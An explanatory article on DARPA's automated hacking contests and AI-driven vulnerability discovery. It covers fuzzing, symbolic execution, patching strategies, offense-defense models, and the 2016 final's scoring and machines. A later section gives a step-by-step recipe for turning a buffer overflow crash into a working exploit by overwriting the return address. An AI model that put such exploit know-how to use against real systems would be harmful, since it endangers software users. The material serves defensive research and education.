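# The DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge and AI Cyber Challenge: what automated hacking contests show about attack and repair

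## The two contests and the question they are asked to settle

The Cyber Grand Challenge (2014–2016) and the AI Cyber Challenge (2023–2025) were public contests for computer systems that find and repair security flaws in software with no human help. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the US Department of Defense, ran both contests and calls these systems cyber reasoning systems. Seven systems competed in each final. The 2016 systems attacked and defended purpose-built programs on a closed network. The 2025 systems searched real open-source projects to which the organisers had added flaws.

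The contests matter because they bear on an older question in computer security. Whoever finds a software flaw can use it to break in or can repair it, so it is not obvious whether attackers or the people who repair software gain more if machines take over the work.

### The life of one flaw

Suppose volunteers maintain a free library (code that other programs reuse) for reading photographs, and one of them adds support for captions. In the photograph file, one byte gives the caption's length and the caption follows. The new code sets aside 64 bytes of memory, called a buffer, and copies in as many bytes as the length byte specifies, without checking that they fit. A 200-byte caption therefore fills the buffer, and its last 136 bytes overwrite whatever is next in memory, which is called a buffer overflow. The overwritten memory often holds the address of the code the program will run after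 the copying ends, so someone who chooses those 136 bytes carefully can control what the program does next. The mistake is therefore a vulnerability, a flaw that someone can use to make software do what its owner does not want.

The project's maintainers, who decide which changes go into the code, test it with short captions and do not notice the flaw. It is a zero-day until they learn of it.

A common way to look for such flaws is fuzzing, which means running a program on many altered inputs to see which make it fail. A library does not run by itself, so somebody first writes a harness, a small program that feeds test inputs into one part of the library, here the caption reader. The fuzzer then takes ordinary photographs, changes bytes roughly at random, and eventually produces a large length byte. But suppose the code looks for a caption only after a particular four-byte marker, which none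 of the sample photographs contains. Random guessing would need about 4.3 billion tries (2³²) to hit the marker, or some fifty days at a thousand tries a second. Symbolic execution avoids this guessing by treating the input bytes as unknowns. It collects the conditions along the path to the faulty copying step (four bytes equal to the marker, a length above 64) and solves for a file that meets them all. *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's account of the system that won the AI Cyber Challenge, lists fuzzing and symbolic execution as typical techniques of the 2016 machines. By 2025 the contestants also had large language models.

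The file this search produces is a proof of vulnerability because it crashes the program, which shows that the flaw exists and that an input can reach it. A working attack must also put the right bytes in the right place and get past any protections. The two contests required different kinds of proof. In 2016 a proof had to gain control of the program or read its memory. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) explains that in 2025 an input that triggered abnormal behaviour, such as a crash, was enough.

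The next step is the patch, a change meant to remove the vulnerability and keep the program working. Refusing any file whose length byte is exactly 200 stops the known crash, but a length of 201 still triggers the flaw. Dropping captions altogether removes the flaw but also the feature. Refusing every caption over 64 bytes is also wrong if the file format allows 255, because valid photographs will no longer open. Enlarging the buffer to 256 bytes is the only correct patch of the four. It removes the cause, since a single byte cannot hold a number above 255, and leaves the intended behaviour unchanged. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, 2026) applies much the same standard to machine-written patches, requiring that a patch close every known route of attack without wrongly changing what the application does. A check that only replays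 the crashing file would accept all four patches.

A maintainer then reviews the change and releases a new version of the library. The makers of photo apps have to add it to their apps, and their users have to install the updates. A camera with the old library built in may never receive it. Attackers can exploit the flaw from March until the last installation, and the published patch shows them where to look. Heartbleed, a real flaw in software that encrypts web traffic, went undiscovered for nearly two and a half years. By the time a fix circulated in spring 2014, it had left an estimated half a million secure servers open to theft (DARPA, 2016).

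### Capture the flag

Security specialists practise this cycle in a game called capture the flag. In the version relevant here, the organisers give each team its own copy of the same network service, which contains hidden flaws and a secret piece of data called the flag. A team that finds a flaw in its own copy can patch it and also use it to attack rivals' copies and steal their flags. Every team must keep its service running, because otherwise a team could block all attacks by switching its service off.

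*AIs as Computer Hackers*, an essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier on his blog Schneier on Security, equates the game with the software vulnerability life cycle. The comparison is nearly right, but the game skips the slow final stage, in which a maintainer has to accept a patch and users have to install it. Teams in the game deploy their own patches.

DARPA adopted this format for 2016 and replaced the human players with machines. LegitBS then ran the human tournament at the hacker conference DEF CON, and its *What is Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) describes DARPA's version as capture the flag for autonomous computers.

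### From 2013 to 2025

DARPA announced the Cyber Grand Challenge in October 2013 (DARPA, 2013). At the kickoff in June 2014, it released DECREE, a test platform built on Linux and deliberately incompatible with all other software (DARPA, *Cyber Grand Challenge Announces 1st Group of Teams*, 2014). DARPA (2015) counted 104 registered teams, of which 28 reached the qualifying event in June 2015. Their machines had 24 hours to work through 131 programs. Seven teams advanced to the final, each with $750,000 to prepare. The final took place in Las Vegas alongside DEF CON and ran for 96 rounds in a little over nine hours, according to Lunge Technology's archive of the event, *Cyber Grand Challenge*. The winning machine, Mayhem, then entered the human tournament at DEF CON and came last overall.

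DARPA held the event only once. The White House launched a successor on 9 August 2023 with *Biden-Harris Administration Launches Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge to Protect America's Critical Software* (2023), offering almost $20 million in prizes and a further $7 million for small businesses that wanted to compete. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to make their models available. According to DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) joined in March 2024 and enlarged the prize pool. DARPA (2024) put the total at $29.5 million by the semifinal that August. Seven of the 42 entrants advanced from the semifinal and received $2 million each. To accept the money and compete in the final, they had to agree to publish their systems as open-source software. The final ran for around 143 hours, and DARPA announced the winners in *AI Cyber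 Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

| | Cyber Grand Challenge | AI Cyber Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers | DARPA | DARPA and ARPA-H |
| Final | 4 August 2016 | August 2025 |
| First place | Mayhem (ForAllSecure), $2 million | Atlantis (Team Atlanta), $4 million |
| Second place | Xandra (TECHx), $1 million | Buttercup (Trail of Bits), $3 million |
| Third place | Mechanical Phish (Shellphish), $750,000 | RoboDuck (Theori), $1.5 million |
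| Software under test | Custom programs for DECREE | Open-source projects in C and Java |
| Attacks on rivals | Yes | No |

Some people competed in both contests. Shellphish, a team that grew out of the University of California, Santa Barbara, reached both finals, and Tyler Nighswander of Theori had been on the winning team in 2016.

### The hope and the worry

DARPA's case for the first contest was mostly about time. According to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Seeks Automation Revolution in Computer Security* (2016), it could take over a year to detect a flaw and deploy a fix by hand, and the delay gave attackers a permanent advantage. If machines could do the same work in seconds, most of that delay would disappear. DARPA hoped that such machines might someday overturn "today's attacker-dominated status quo" (*CGC*, the programme's summary page). The volume of new software was another argument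 for automation. Brumley (2018), who led the team behind Mayhem, pointed out in *The Cyber Grand Challenge* that a new app appeared in the Google and Apple stores every 13 seconds, far too fast for experts to check each one.

DARPA acknowledged on its original programme page, *Cyber Grand Challenge*, that the first generation of machines would be unable to defend production networks or compete seriously with expert analysts.

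The argument from time holds only if automation speeds up repair more than it speeds up attack. On the day of the 2016 final, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, explained why it might not. EFF accepted that automatic tools could help defenders, who until then had to find every serious flaw while an attacker needed only one. But the same tools could write and launch attacks. EFF imagined a worm that discovers new zero-days as it spreads, and noted that many connected devices have no means of receiving a patch. Such devices had been fairly safe because few hackers would spend weeks on an unpopular thermostat, but a machine that can do the work with little human effort removes that protection. Fortune (2016) also reported that a program can find flaws by fairly straightforward repetition, whereas patching them automatically is more complex.

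EFF saw little immediate danger, since tools built for DECREE would need heavy modification before they worked on ordinary computers. It asked what would happen if a later contest used common software, as the AI Cyber Challenge did. That contest's rules also made the finished systems public. These systems were less complete as weapons than the 2016 machines because they had to produce only crashes, not working attacks. DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, said in August 2025 that the technology would give defenders a much-needed edge. But two months later, Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) listed the 54 flaws the contestants found among the signs that AI agents were learning to hack at computer speed. The findings support either view, since attack and repair both start with finding a flaw.

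### Four meanings of "favours the patcher"

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collected nine arguments from the literature that AI favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. Some of this disagreement is about facts, and some comes from the word "favours", which can refer to success rates, cost and speed, strategy, or harm.

On success rates, the claim is that machines fix flaws more often than they find them. Whether this is true can depend on how the repair rate is calculated. If a machine finds 60 of 100 flaws and repairs 45, it has repaired 75% of the flaws it found but 45% of all the flaws, so its repair rate is above its 60% discovery rate by the first measure and below it by the second. In the 2015 qualifier, the teams together fixed all 590 flaws known to the organisers, though LegitBS credits them with finding flaws in only "more than 99" of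 the 131 programs. This suggests that some machines fixed flaws they had never demonstrated.

A machine may repair most flaws and still take longer, or spend more, than an attacker who needs only one, so cost and speed are a separate question. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) defines the "offense-defense balance" as a comparison of what each side must invest. Comparing the price of a single patch with the price of a single attack is not enough to determine that balance. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (Schneier on Security, April 2026) observes that an attacker can spread the cost of one discovery over many targets, while a defender who patches a flaw denies it to attackers for good.

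A contestant might also ask whether a machine that concentrates on defence scores better than one that attacks. Only the Cyber Grand Challenge can supply direct evidence, because its machines attacked each other and earned points for protecting hosts, finding rivals' weaknesses and keeping the software working. The AI Cyber Challenge scored discovery and repair without opponents, and its teams interacted only when the organisers tested each patch against the crashing inputs that all the teams had submitted. A patch earned up to six points and a proof of a vulnerability at most two. Zhang and colleagues explain that these values reflected the developer time each would save. A high score for repair in 2025 therefore partly reflects the organisers' priorities and would not show that repair beats attack.

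Harm to real users is the meaning that matters most outside a contest and the hardest to measure in one. It depends on who installs the patch and when, and on whether attackers exploit the flaw first. The gap between a finished patch and a protected user has become more pressing as automated systems find and patch more flaws. In November 2026 OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described an automated pipeline that finds flaws, exploits them and writes patches. In one run it confirmed and generated patches for 948 Linux flaws, each of which could let someone with limited access to a computer gain more control of it. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 a flaw. Each patch protects a user only after the Linux maintainers accept it and the computer's owner installs it.

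## What theory predicts when attackers and patchers have the same tools

An attacker with tools like OpenAI's could run the same kind of search over Linux. Two simple arguments about what would happen next lead to opposite conclusions.

EFF points out that an attacker needs only one open flaw, while the patcher has to close them all. *The zero-days are numbered*, an April 2026 post by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, gives this as the reason attackers have had the advantage, since a browser contains too much code to defend completely with the older tools. But one flaw is often not enough to attack well-defended software. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a closed-off process with few privileges, so attackers try to combine a flaw in the code that displays pages with another in the sandbox.

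The argument for the patcher is that a program has a finite number of flaws, so someone who keeps finding and fixing them should eventually have none left to fix. Patchers can also search new code before they release it, when its flaws can't harm anyone. The maintainers of the photograph library could have fuzzed their caption reader before shipping it. If they had kept the source code private, they could also have inspected it more easily than outsiders could, although in open-source projects both sides can read the code.

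After fixing 271 Firefox vulnerabilities that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had identified, Mozilla concluded that "we are entering a world where we can finally find them all". It reasoned that attackers have an advantage when people can find flaws that machines cannot, because an attacker can spend months of skilled work on a single flaw. That advantage shrinks if machines can find every flaw that people can.

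Researchers have built separate models for two questions that both arguments leave open: what a person who finds a flaw should do with it, and how good the tools must be before the patcher benefits.

### One flaw and two players

*How Shall We Play a Game?* (Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2017) analyzes when it is better to attack with a newly found flaw and when it is better to patch it. Its six authors included Brumley, of the Mayhem team, and four researchers from the university where Shellphish began. The game has two players, such as two countries, that both run the vulnerable software, so each is both an attacker and a patcher. It covers a single flaw and is played in rounds.

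A player who knows the flaw can attack the rival, stockpile the flaw for later use, or publish a patch, while a player who does not know it can only wait. Bao and colleagues treat disclosing and patching as one move, because news of a flaw usually comes with a patch or a workaround. Once a patch is published, both players install it gradually, and any machine without it remains open to attack.

Attacking and patching both give information away. The victim of an attack may capture the exploit (the input or program that carries out the attack) and use it against the attacker, which Bao and colleagues call a ricochet. A rival can work out what a published patch fixes and build an exploit from it, though this takes several rounds.

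Each player sees only published patches and the attacks it detects, so it has to estimate whether the other has found the flaw, using what it knows of the other's skill. Suppose a player thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival already knows the flaw, and the rival has a 10% chance of finding it in any round. After one more round without an attack or a patch, the estimate rises to 28%, because 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. Bao and colleagues include these estimates in the state of a zero-sum game and solve it backwards from a final round. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

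Once a patch is public, the flaw is no longer secret, so the player who did not publish the patch should attack as soon as it has an exploit and continue until the rival has finished patching. Before that, the best move depends on the players' skills. In one example, player 1 finds the flaw with probability 0.8 in each round and player 2 with probability 0.01. An attack is worth 2 points a round to player 1 and 20 to player 2, who also has a 90% chance of capturing an exploit and reusing it. Player 1 should not attack, because it would lose far more points if player 2 reused the exploit than it would gain from the attack. It should not stockpile the flaw either, because player 2 may find it independently, so it patches at once. Player 2 needs 20 rounds to turn the patch into an exploit, and by then player 1 has patched all its machines. The best strategy for both players is to disclose the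 flaw and never attack.

In an earlier model, which allowed each player only one move, at least one player should always attack. But the peaceful outcome is fragile. If neither player can capture exploits, both attack until the end. If player 2 takes 20 rounds to install the patch instead of ten, player 1 attacks, because it finishes its own patching while some of player 2's machines are still vulnerable. In another example, the best plan is to disclose the flaw, spend two rounds patching and then attack the slower rival. Disclosure benefits a player who has a lot to lose, patches quickly and faces a rival likely to capture an exploit or find the flaw anyway.

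Bao and colleagues then replayed the 2016 final, using their model to choose moves for Shellphish, which had finished third. The real Shellphish machine had attacked and patched as soon as it could, so its record gave a fair picture of its technical skill. The researchers treated the other six teams as one opponent, estimated both sides' skills from the first 15 rounds and applied the model from then on. Shellphish's total rose 5.5%, from 254,452 points to 268,543. That would have put it about 6,500 points ahead of the team that came second and about 1,500 behind the winner, and earned it another $250,000 in prize money.

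Some of the better moves involved less patching. In a separate replay of rounds 80 to 95, the score rose on five of 11 programs and fell on none. The model withdrew some patches after a single round, once it could compare the performance lost to each patch with what Shellphish would lose to attacks without it. The other teams in these replays repeat what they did in 2016, whereas real opponents might have responded, so the 5.5% gain is an estimate of what better strategy was worth against opponents who never adapt.

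The model also gives its players unlimited resources. *Adversarial Knapsack and Secondary Effects of Common Information for Cyber Operations* (Goohs, Savin and colleagues, 2024) adds budgets to a capture-the-flag game, so each side must choose which flaws are worth its effort. Because severity scores and patching costs are public, each side can predict the other's choice and try to counter it.

### Why more searching can help attackers first

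A strategy for one flaw does not show what happens to a whole program when both sides search harder. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, tackled this with a simple formula. They measure the attacker's success by the number of zero-days it acquires, meaning flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has not. Let N be the number of flaws, and let A and D be the effort that the attacker and the defender put into searching, in units that each find one flaw on average. As long as neither effort exceeds N, the expected number of zero-days is

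A × (N − D) / N

The attacker finds A flaws, and the defender has missed each of them with probability (N − D)/N. If a program has ten flaws and both sides spend one unit each, the attacker holds 0.9 zero-days on average. The average rises to 2.5 at five units each, then falls to 1.6 at eight and zero at ten.

When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaw, so extra effort mostly gives the attacker flaws that the defender has missed. Once both search a great deal, the defender misses very little. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a wall along a border. Invaders can go around a wall that covers half the border, so finishing it more than doubles its value. They found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions and named it offensive-then-defensive scaling.

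The effort an attacker needs follows a similar pattern. To expect one zero-day from the ten flaws, the attacker must spend two units of effort if the defender spends five, five if the defender spends eight, and ten if the defender spends nine. If the defender spends more than nine, no amount of effort is enough.

In this model, better search tools have the same effect as more effort. Automation that starts from a low level would therefore help attackers at first and, if it goes far enough, defenders later.

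Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that no new flaws appear during the search. In practice, they write, defenders would have to find large majorities of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones arrive. It is unclear from past evidence whether they can. Zhang and colleagues cite one study that found no clear depletion of flaws in mature software and another that found flaws declined in the operating system OpenBSD after years of audits. AI may also add flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites Andrew Lohn's 2025 conclusion that AI will probably leave defenders with more products to protect, and more complex ones, although it may also help them design safer software. Mozilla acknowledges that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, and that the complexity of bugs could rise as fast as the ability to find them.

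### A worked example

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw stops being a zero-day as soon as the defender finds it, but a real flaw stays open until users have a correct patch. The following illustration adds the patching step, using invented numbers.

A program has N flaws. The attacker finds each with probability p and the patcher with probability q. A share f of the patcher's finds is correctly fixed and installed in time. If the two sides' finds are independent, the attacker holds any given flaw while it is still open with probability p(1 − qf). The chance that the attacker holds at least one open flaw is

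1 − [1 − p(1 − qf)]^N

The exponent N represents the attacker's advantage of needing only one flaw, and qf represents the patcher's progress through a finite stock of flaws. The results below assume ten flaws and equally good tools (p = q).

| Share of flaws each side finds | Chance of an open flaw, f = 1 | Average open flaws, f = 1 | Chance of an open flaw, f = 0.6 | Average open flaws, f = 0.6 |
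|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 2.1 | 0.94 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 2.5 | 0.99 | 3.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 1.6 | above 0.99 | 4.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.5 | above 0.99 | 4.1 |

When every find leads to a timely fix (f = 1), the attacker's chance rises and then falls as both sides' tools improve, as in the model without patches, but the fall comes late. The chance is still 0.83 when both sides find 80% of the flaws, and tools that find 95% leave the program no safer than tools that find 5%. In a larger program, with 100 flaws instead of ten, the chance at 95% is above 0.99, and both sides would have to find about 99.5% of the flaws to bring it down to 0.39.

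When only 60% of the patcher's finds are fixed in time, the fall almost disappears. The average number of open flaws, Np(1 − fp), rises until p reaches 1/(2f), which is 0.83 for f = 0.6. If f is one half or less, the turning point is at or beyond p = 1, so better shared tools never help the patcher. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, set the same condition when he agreed with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, assuming they can patch and get those patches to users quickly.

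One reason f may be low is that repair involves more steps than attack. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the race over each flaw in weekly rounds, with each side attempting one step per round. The attacker must find the flaw and write an exploit, or derive one from a published patch. The patcher must find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, then wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it. Most steps succeed only with some probability. At the rates assumed for Claude Mythos Preview, an attacker working alone takes about seven weeks on average to get a working exploit, and the patcher takes about ten weeks to ship a patch.

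When the attacker and defender in this model both moved from OpenAI's older GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's losses hardly changed. Giving the defender Mythos Preview 24 weeks early brought the frequency back to 0.27.

Landolt and colleagues blame the patcher's extra steps for the attacker's advantage, but this seems to be only part of the reason. At the GPT-4o rates, the patcher would ship first on average, after about 35 weeks, while the attacker would need about 39. The attacker pulls ahead with later models because the weekly chance of writing an exploit rises more than sixfold, from 0.04 to 0.26, while the chance of writing a patch rises a little over threefold, from 0.09 to 0.31. These rates are guesses that GPT-5.1 made from test results while playing five kinds of security expert. Landolt and colleagues' model can show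 how an attacker might gain from shared tools, but the size of the gain depends on those guesses.

The worked example also sets p equal to q, but two sides may use the same tool unequally. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether AI benefits attackers or defenders more. It notes that defenders in critical sectors find AI tools hard to adopt without standard ways to assure their quality, a constraint attackers do not face. In that case, q would be below p even if everyone could buy the same model.

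### How often two parties find the same flaw

The formula assumes that the attacker and the patcher find flaws independently. But flaws that are easy for one side to find are probably easy for the other, and similar tools should miss similar flaws. Let r be the probability that the patcher finds a flaw that the attacker has also found. Under independence, r equals q. If r is higher, it replaces q in the formula and the attacker's chance falls. With ten flaws, p = q = 0.5 and f = 1, raising r from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the chance from 0.94 to 0.65. If both sides find exactly the same flaws, the chance is zero. Garfinkel and Dafoe likewise found that correlated discoveries favour the defender. They called the short-term effect of automation ambiguous because they thought automated tools might overlap more than human searchers do.

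Overlap cannot make up for slow repair. In the same example, with f = 0.6 and complete overlap, the attacker's chance is still 0.89.

Before language models, overlap seems to have been low. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by Ablon and Bogart for the research institute RAND, provides the closest measurement to r. It checked a private stockpile of zero-days for signs that other people had found them. According to CyberScoop, others had discovered only 0.87% after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. The security writer Böck objected that nobody could know this without a list of every zero-day everyone else had found. The objection is fair, but it matters less for r, because r concerns only what the patcher finds and patchers usually publish their fixes.

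If these figures are right, patchers fix few of the flaws that attackers have stockpiled. Eric Rescorla made the same argument in 2005 and concluded that searching for flaws in order to fix them does little to hinder attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept this at low levels of effort, where the defender finds too few flaws to matter.

Studies of flaws reported to software makers found more overlap. Andy Ozment analyzed Microsoft bulletins from 2002 to 2004 and found that just under 8% of the flaws had more than one independent discoverer. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities and put the rate at 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. For both products, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure. A Google researcher and a Finnish security firm independently found Heartbleed within days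 of each other.

Language models appear to have made it more common for different people to find the same bug. In April, Willison (2026) quoted the developer Willy Tarreau as saying that reports to the Linux kernel's security list had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in about two years. Tarreau added that the list now receives reports of the same bug from different people every day, which had never happened before. In *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message to a security mailing list, Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026) confirmed that different groups were reporting the same kernel flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix. In the same discussion, Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that maybe a third of its valid security bugs are reported more than once.

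Of these reports, only Bagnall's gives a rate, and it is a rough estimate. More people searching would also produce more duplicates, even if their tools had nothing in common. But Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List* quotes Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, blaming "different people finding the same things with the same tools".

Controlled tests show that the overlap depends on which models the two sides use. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three other models three attempts each at six publicly known bugs linked to Mythos. GPT-5.5 found three, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. A patcher with one of these models would have missed at least half of the six bugs that an attacker with Mythos could find. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested less advanced models on real vulnerabilities that AI had already discovered. All the models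 found the same 21, but 11 went undetected even though the models received the files that contained them. The same number of scans found more vulnerabilities when spread across several models than when repeated with one, because the models missed partly different sets. A patcher can therefore raise r by searching with several models, including those that attackers are likely to use.

Greater overlap also makes delay more dangerous. Maintainers have traditionally kept a reported flaw secret until a patch was ready, often for up to 90 days, on the assumption that nobody else would find it. If independent groups find the same flaw within days, an attacker may well have found it too. In May 2026 the Linux project began to require public reports for bugs found with AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. Bagnall still saw a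 reason to coordinate fixes. Language models make it easier to turn a published patch into an exploit, so it matters more that everyone patches at the same time.

Applying the formula to real systems takes four measurements. The attacker's rate, p, should include only flaws that the attacker can turn into a working attack, so a count of crashes overstates it. The patcher's rate, q, must come from the same set of flaws and a comparable budget. The share f depends on whether a patch is correct, whether the maintainers accept it and whether users install it before an attack. Measuring overlap requires a record of which side found each flaw. If each side finds half the flaws, the fixes, once in place, could close all of the attacker's flaws or none of them, depending on whether both sides found the same half or opposite halves.

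## The 2016 final: rules, machines and results

In the 2016 final, seven machines worked on the same programs with the same hardware. DARPA later released the code they produced and a score file for every round. The files show which programs the machines exploited, for how long, and what each machine gained or lost by patching.

### The arena

DARPA gave each team 64 servers with 1,280 processor cores in total. During the final, an air gap cut the machines off from the teams, who watched from near the stage and could not restart anything that failed.

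The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system that was useful mainly because it was so simple. A program asks its operating system for services through system calls, and a symbolic execution tool needs a model of what each call does. Linux has more than 300 system calls, while DECREE had seven, according to *Mechanical Phish* (2018), an account of the Shellphish machine by Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues. DECREE's calls let a program send data, receive it, wait for it, allocate and free memory, draw random numbers and stop, but not store files. Many members of the Shellphish team thought this simplicity did more than anything else to make the contest possible.

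It also limits what the results can show about ordinary software. Mike Walker, who ran the contest for DARPA, acknowledged in the Department of Defense's *DARPA: Autonomous Bug-Hunting Bots Will Lead to Improved Cybersecurity* that the machines used a huge amount of computing power on small example services, and that the bugs they found were less complex than real ones.

The machines received each program without its source code, as a binary (the machine instructions that a compiler produces), in which the boundaries between variables are hard to recover. If a machine had been given the caption reader from the photograph library, it would have received instructions that copy bytes to an address, and would have had to infer that there was only 64 bytes of space there. Every program was a new network service containing at least one synthetic vulnerability (a flaw that the organisers had added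 on purpose). The program's author had to supply a working attack on each flaw, so the organisers knew that every program was exploitable.

Each of the 96 rounds lasted at least five minutes. The organisers introduced 82 programs over the day and usually kept 15 in play at once. In any round a machine could submit attacks, patches and network filters, which inspect incoming traffic and block whatever looks hostile.

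An attack had to prove a vulnerability in one of two ways. The first was to crash a rival's program while setting two of the processor's registers to agreed values, including the one that holds the address of the next instruction, which stood in for taking control of a computer. The second was to read four consecutive bytes from a page of memory that held random data, which stood in for stealing a secret. A machine could aim a different attack at each rival and try it up to ten times a round.

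Installing a patch took the program offline for one round. Meanwhile, every rival could download the patched binary, look for flaws the patch had missed or introduced, and adapt its attacks.

### The score and the reasons for it

Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, describe the scoring formula, which they helped to design. For each program in each round, a machine earned

100 × availability × security × evaluation

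Availability ran from 0 to 1 and was the lower of two marks. The first depended on how many of the organisers' functional tests the program still passed, and the second fell if the program ran more slowly than the original or used more memory, processor time or disk space, though the first 5% of extra time or memory carried no penalty. Security was 2, or 1 if any rival exploited the program in that round. Evaluation was 1 + n/6, where n is the number of rivals against which the machine's own attack on that program succeeded.

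| What happens to one program in one round | Availability | Security | Evaluation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine is idle and nobody exploits the program | 1 | 2 | 1 | 200 |
| The machine is idle and a rival exploits the program | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| The program is safe and the machine exploits two rivals | 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 267 |
| The program is safe and the machine exploits all six rivals | 1 | 2 | 2 | 400 |
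| The machine is installing a patch | 0 | any | any | 0 |

These values determined when a patch was worthwhile. While a rival was exploiting a program, an otherwise idle machine scored 100 points a round from it. A patch forfeited those 100 points for one round and then restored the score to 200, so the machine recovered the loss after one more round. If nobody was attacking, the same patch forfeited 200 points and gained nothing unless an attack came later. Successful attacks were worth less, since each added a sixth to the evaluation factor, or at most 33 points per rival per round.

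Price and colleagues multiplied the three factors to signal that a machine could not win by excelling at just one. They included slowness in the score because it has kept many security products from catching on. They judged security by attacks because no known technique can list every exploitable flaw in a program.

The round of downtime imitated real services, whose owners rarely tolerate interruptions, and discouraged machines from repeatedly replacing their programs. According to *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), rivals had access to patches so that contestants wouldn't rely on ones that worked only as long as nobody looked at them.

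In the 2015 qualifier, the organisers tested each patch against their own attacks, and a machine that stopped none of them scored zero for the program, however well it attacked. They dropped these tests for the final because attacks written for the original program were unlikely to work on its replacements. In the final, a machine lost points for a flaw only if a rival exploited it.

The qualifier's tests were also flawed, because they counted a crash as a failure but accepted a program that shut itself down. Team Shellphish examined other teams' patches and found that at least one finalist had replaced each crashing instruction with a command to exit. So for some of the 590 flaws counted as fixed in the qualifier, the patch only made the program exit instead of crash.

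### How the machines found and exploited flaws

Every finalist used the fuzzer American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which records which parts of a program each input reaches, keeps the inputs that reach new code, and alters them further. Mechanical Phish combined AFL with symbolic execution in a tool called Driller. AFL ran until it reached a check that its altered inputs could not pass, such as the four-byte marker in the caption example. Driller then traced AFL's most interesting inputs through the program symbolically, solved for a change that would make the program take an unexplored branch, and passed the new input back to AFL. Symbolic execution alone would have been too slow, because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the number of branches.

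Mayhem began as a research tool at Carnegie Mellon University. *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code*, by Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, describes a version that found bugs in binaries and produced a working exploit for each one it reported. Mayhem's makers regarded symbolic execution as the promising method. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) recounts that they concluded during the contest that looking for a single best technique was a mistake. Fuzzing found 67% of Mayhem's bugs and symbolic execution 33%, though the symbolic tool had often led the fuzzer to the right part of the code.

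Xandra, built by the company GrammaTech and the University of Virginia, devoted about 80% of its computing resources to attack. GrammaTech put Xandra's fuzzing rate at 1.8 million operations a second. Xandra also used the network traffic that the organisers supplied, which included thousands of legitimate sessions with each program. Recorded sessions make good starting points for a fuzzer, but some programs issue a random code at login and require the user to repeat it, so a replayed session fails at once. According to GrammaTech's blog post *The Cyber Grand Challenge*, Xandra compared the recorded replies with the ones it was getting, guessed which characters were the code, and substituted the new one.

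A machine still had to turn each crash into an exploit. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues illustrate this with a function that sets aside 20 bytes for a user's name. As in the caption example, the next bytes in memory, here four of them, tell the program where to continue afterwards (the return address). The machine proceeds as follows:

1. The fuzzer sends a name that is too long, and the program crashes.
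2. Mechanical Phish replays the crash symbolically and finds that the next instruction's address equals bytes 21 to 24 of the input.
3. It adds two conditions: bytes 1 to 20 must contain a short program of the attacker's, and bytes 21 to 24 must contain the address where that program will sit.
4. A solver produces an input that satisfies both conditions along with everything else the path requires. This input is the exploit.

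Mechanical Phish had a list of such recipes for different kinds of crash. A human attacker often uses one feature of a program to arrange its memory before triggering the bug. Mechanical Phish could not do this, so it relied on the fuzzer happening to produce a crash with the memory already arranged as needed.

### How they patched, and when

A machine could patch a program in two ways. A targeted patch changes the code around a known flaw. Hardening adds general protection to the whole program and requires no knowledge of any flaw.

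Mechanical Phish relied entirely on hardening in the final, because its makers had run short of people to finish and test targeted patches. One of its techniques scrambled every return address with a random number when a function began and unscrambled it when the function ended. If an attacker overwrote the address in between, the unscrambling turned the attacker's value into an unpredictable one. Xandra instead placed a one-byte marker after each function call. Before returning, the program checked that the address led to a marker and shut down if it did not. Xandra and Mayhem also made targeted patches. Mayhem hardened a program first and then added safety checks around any bug it found.

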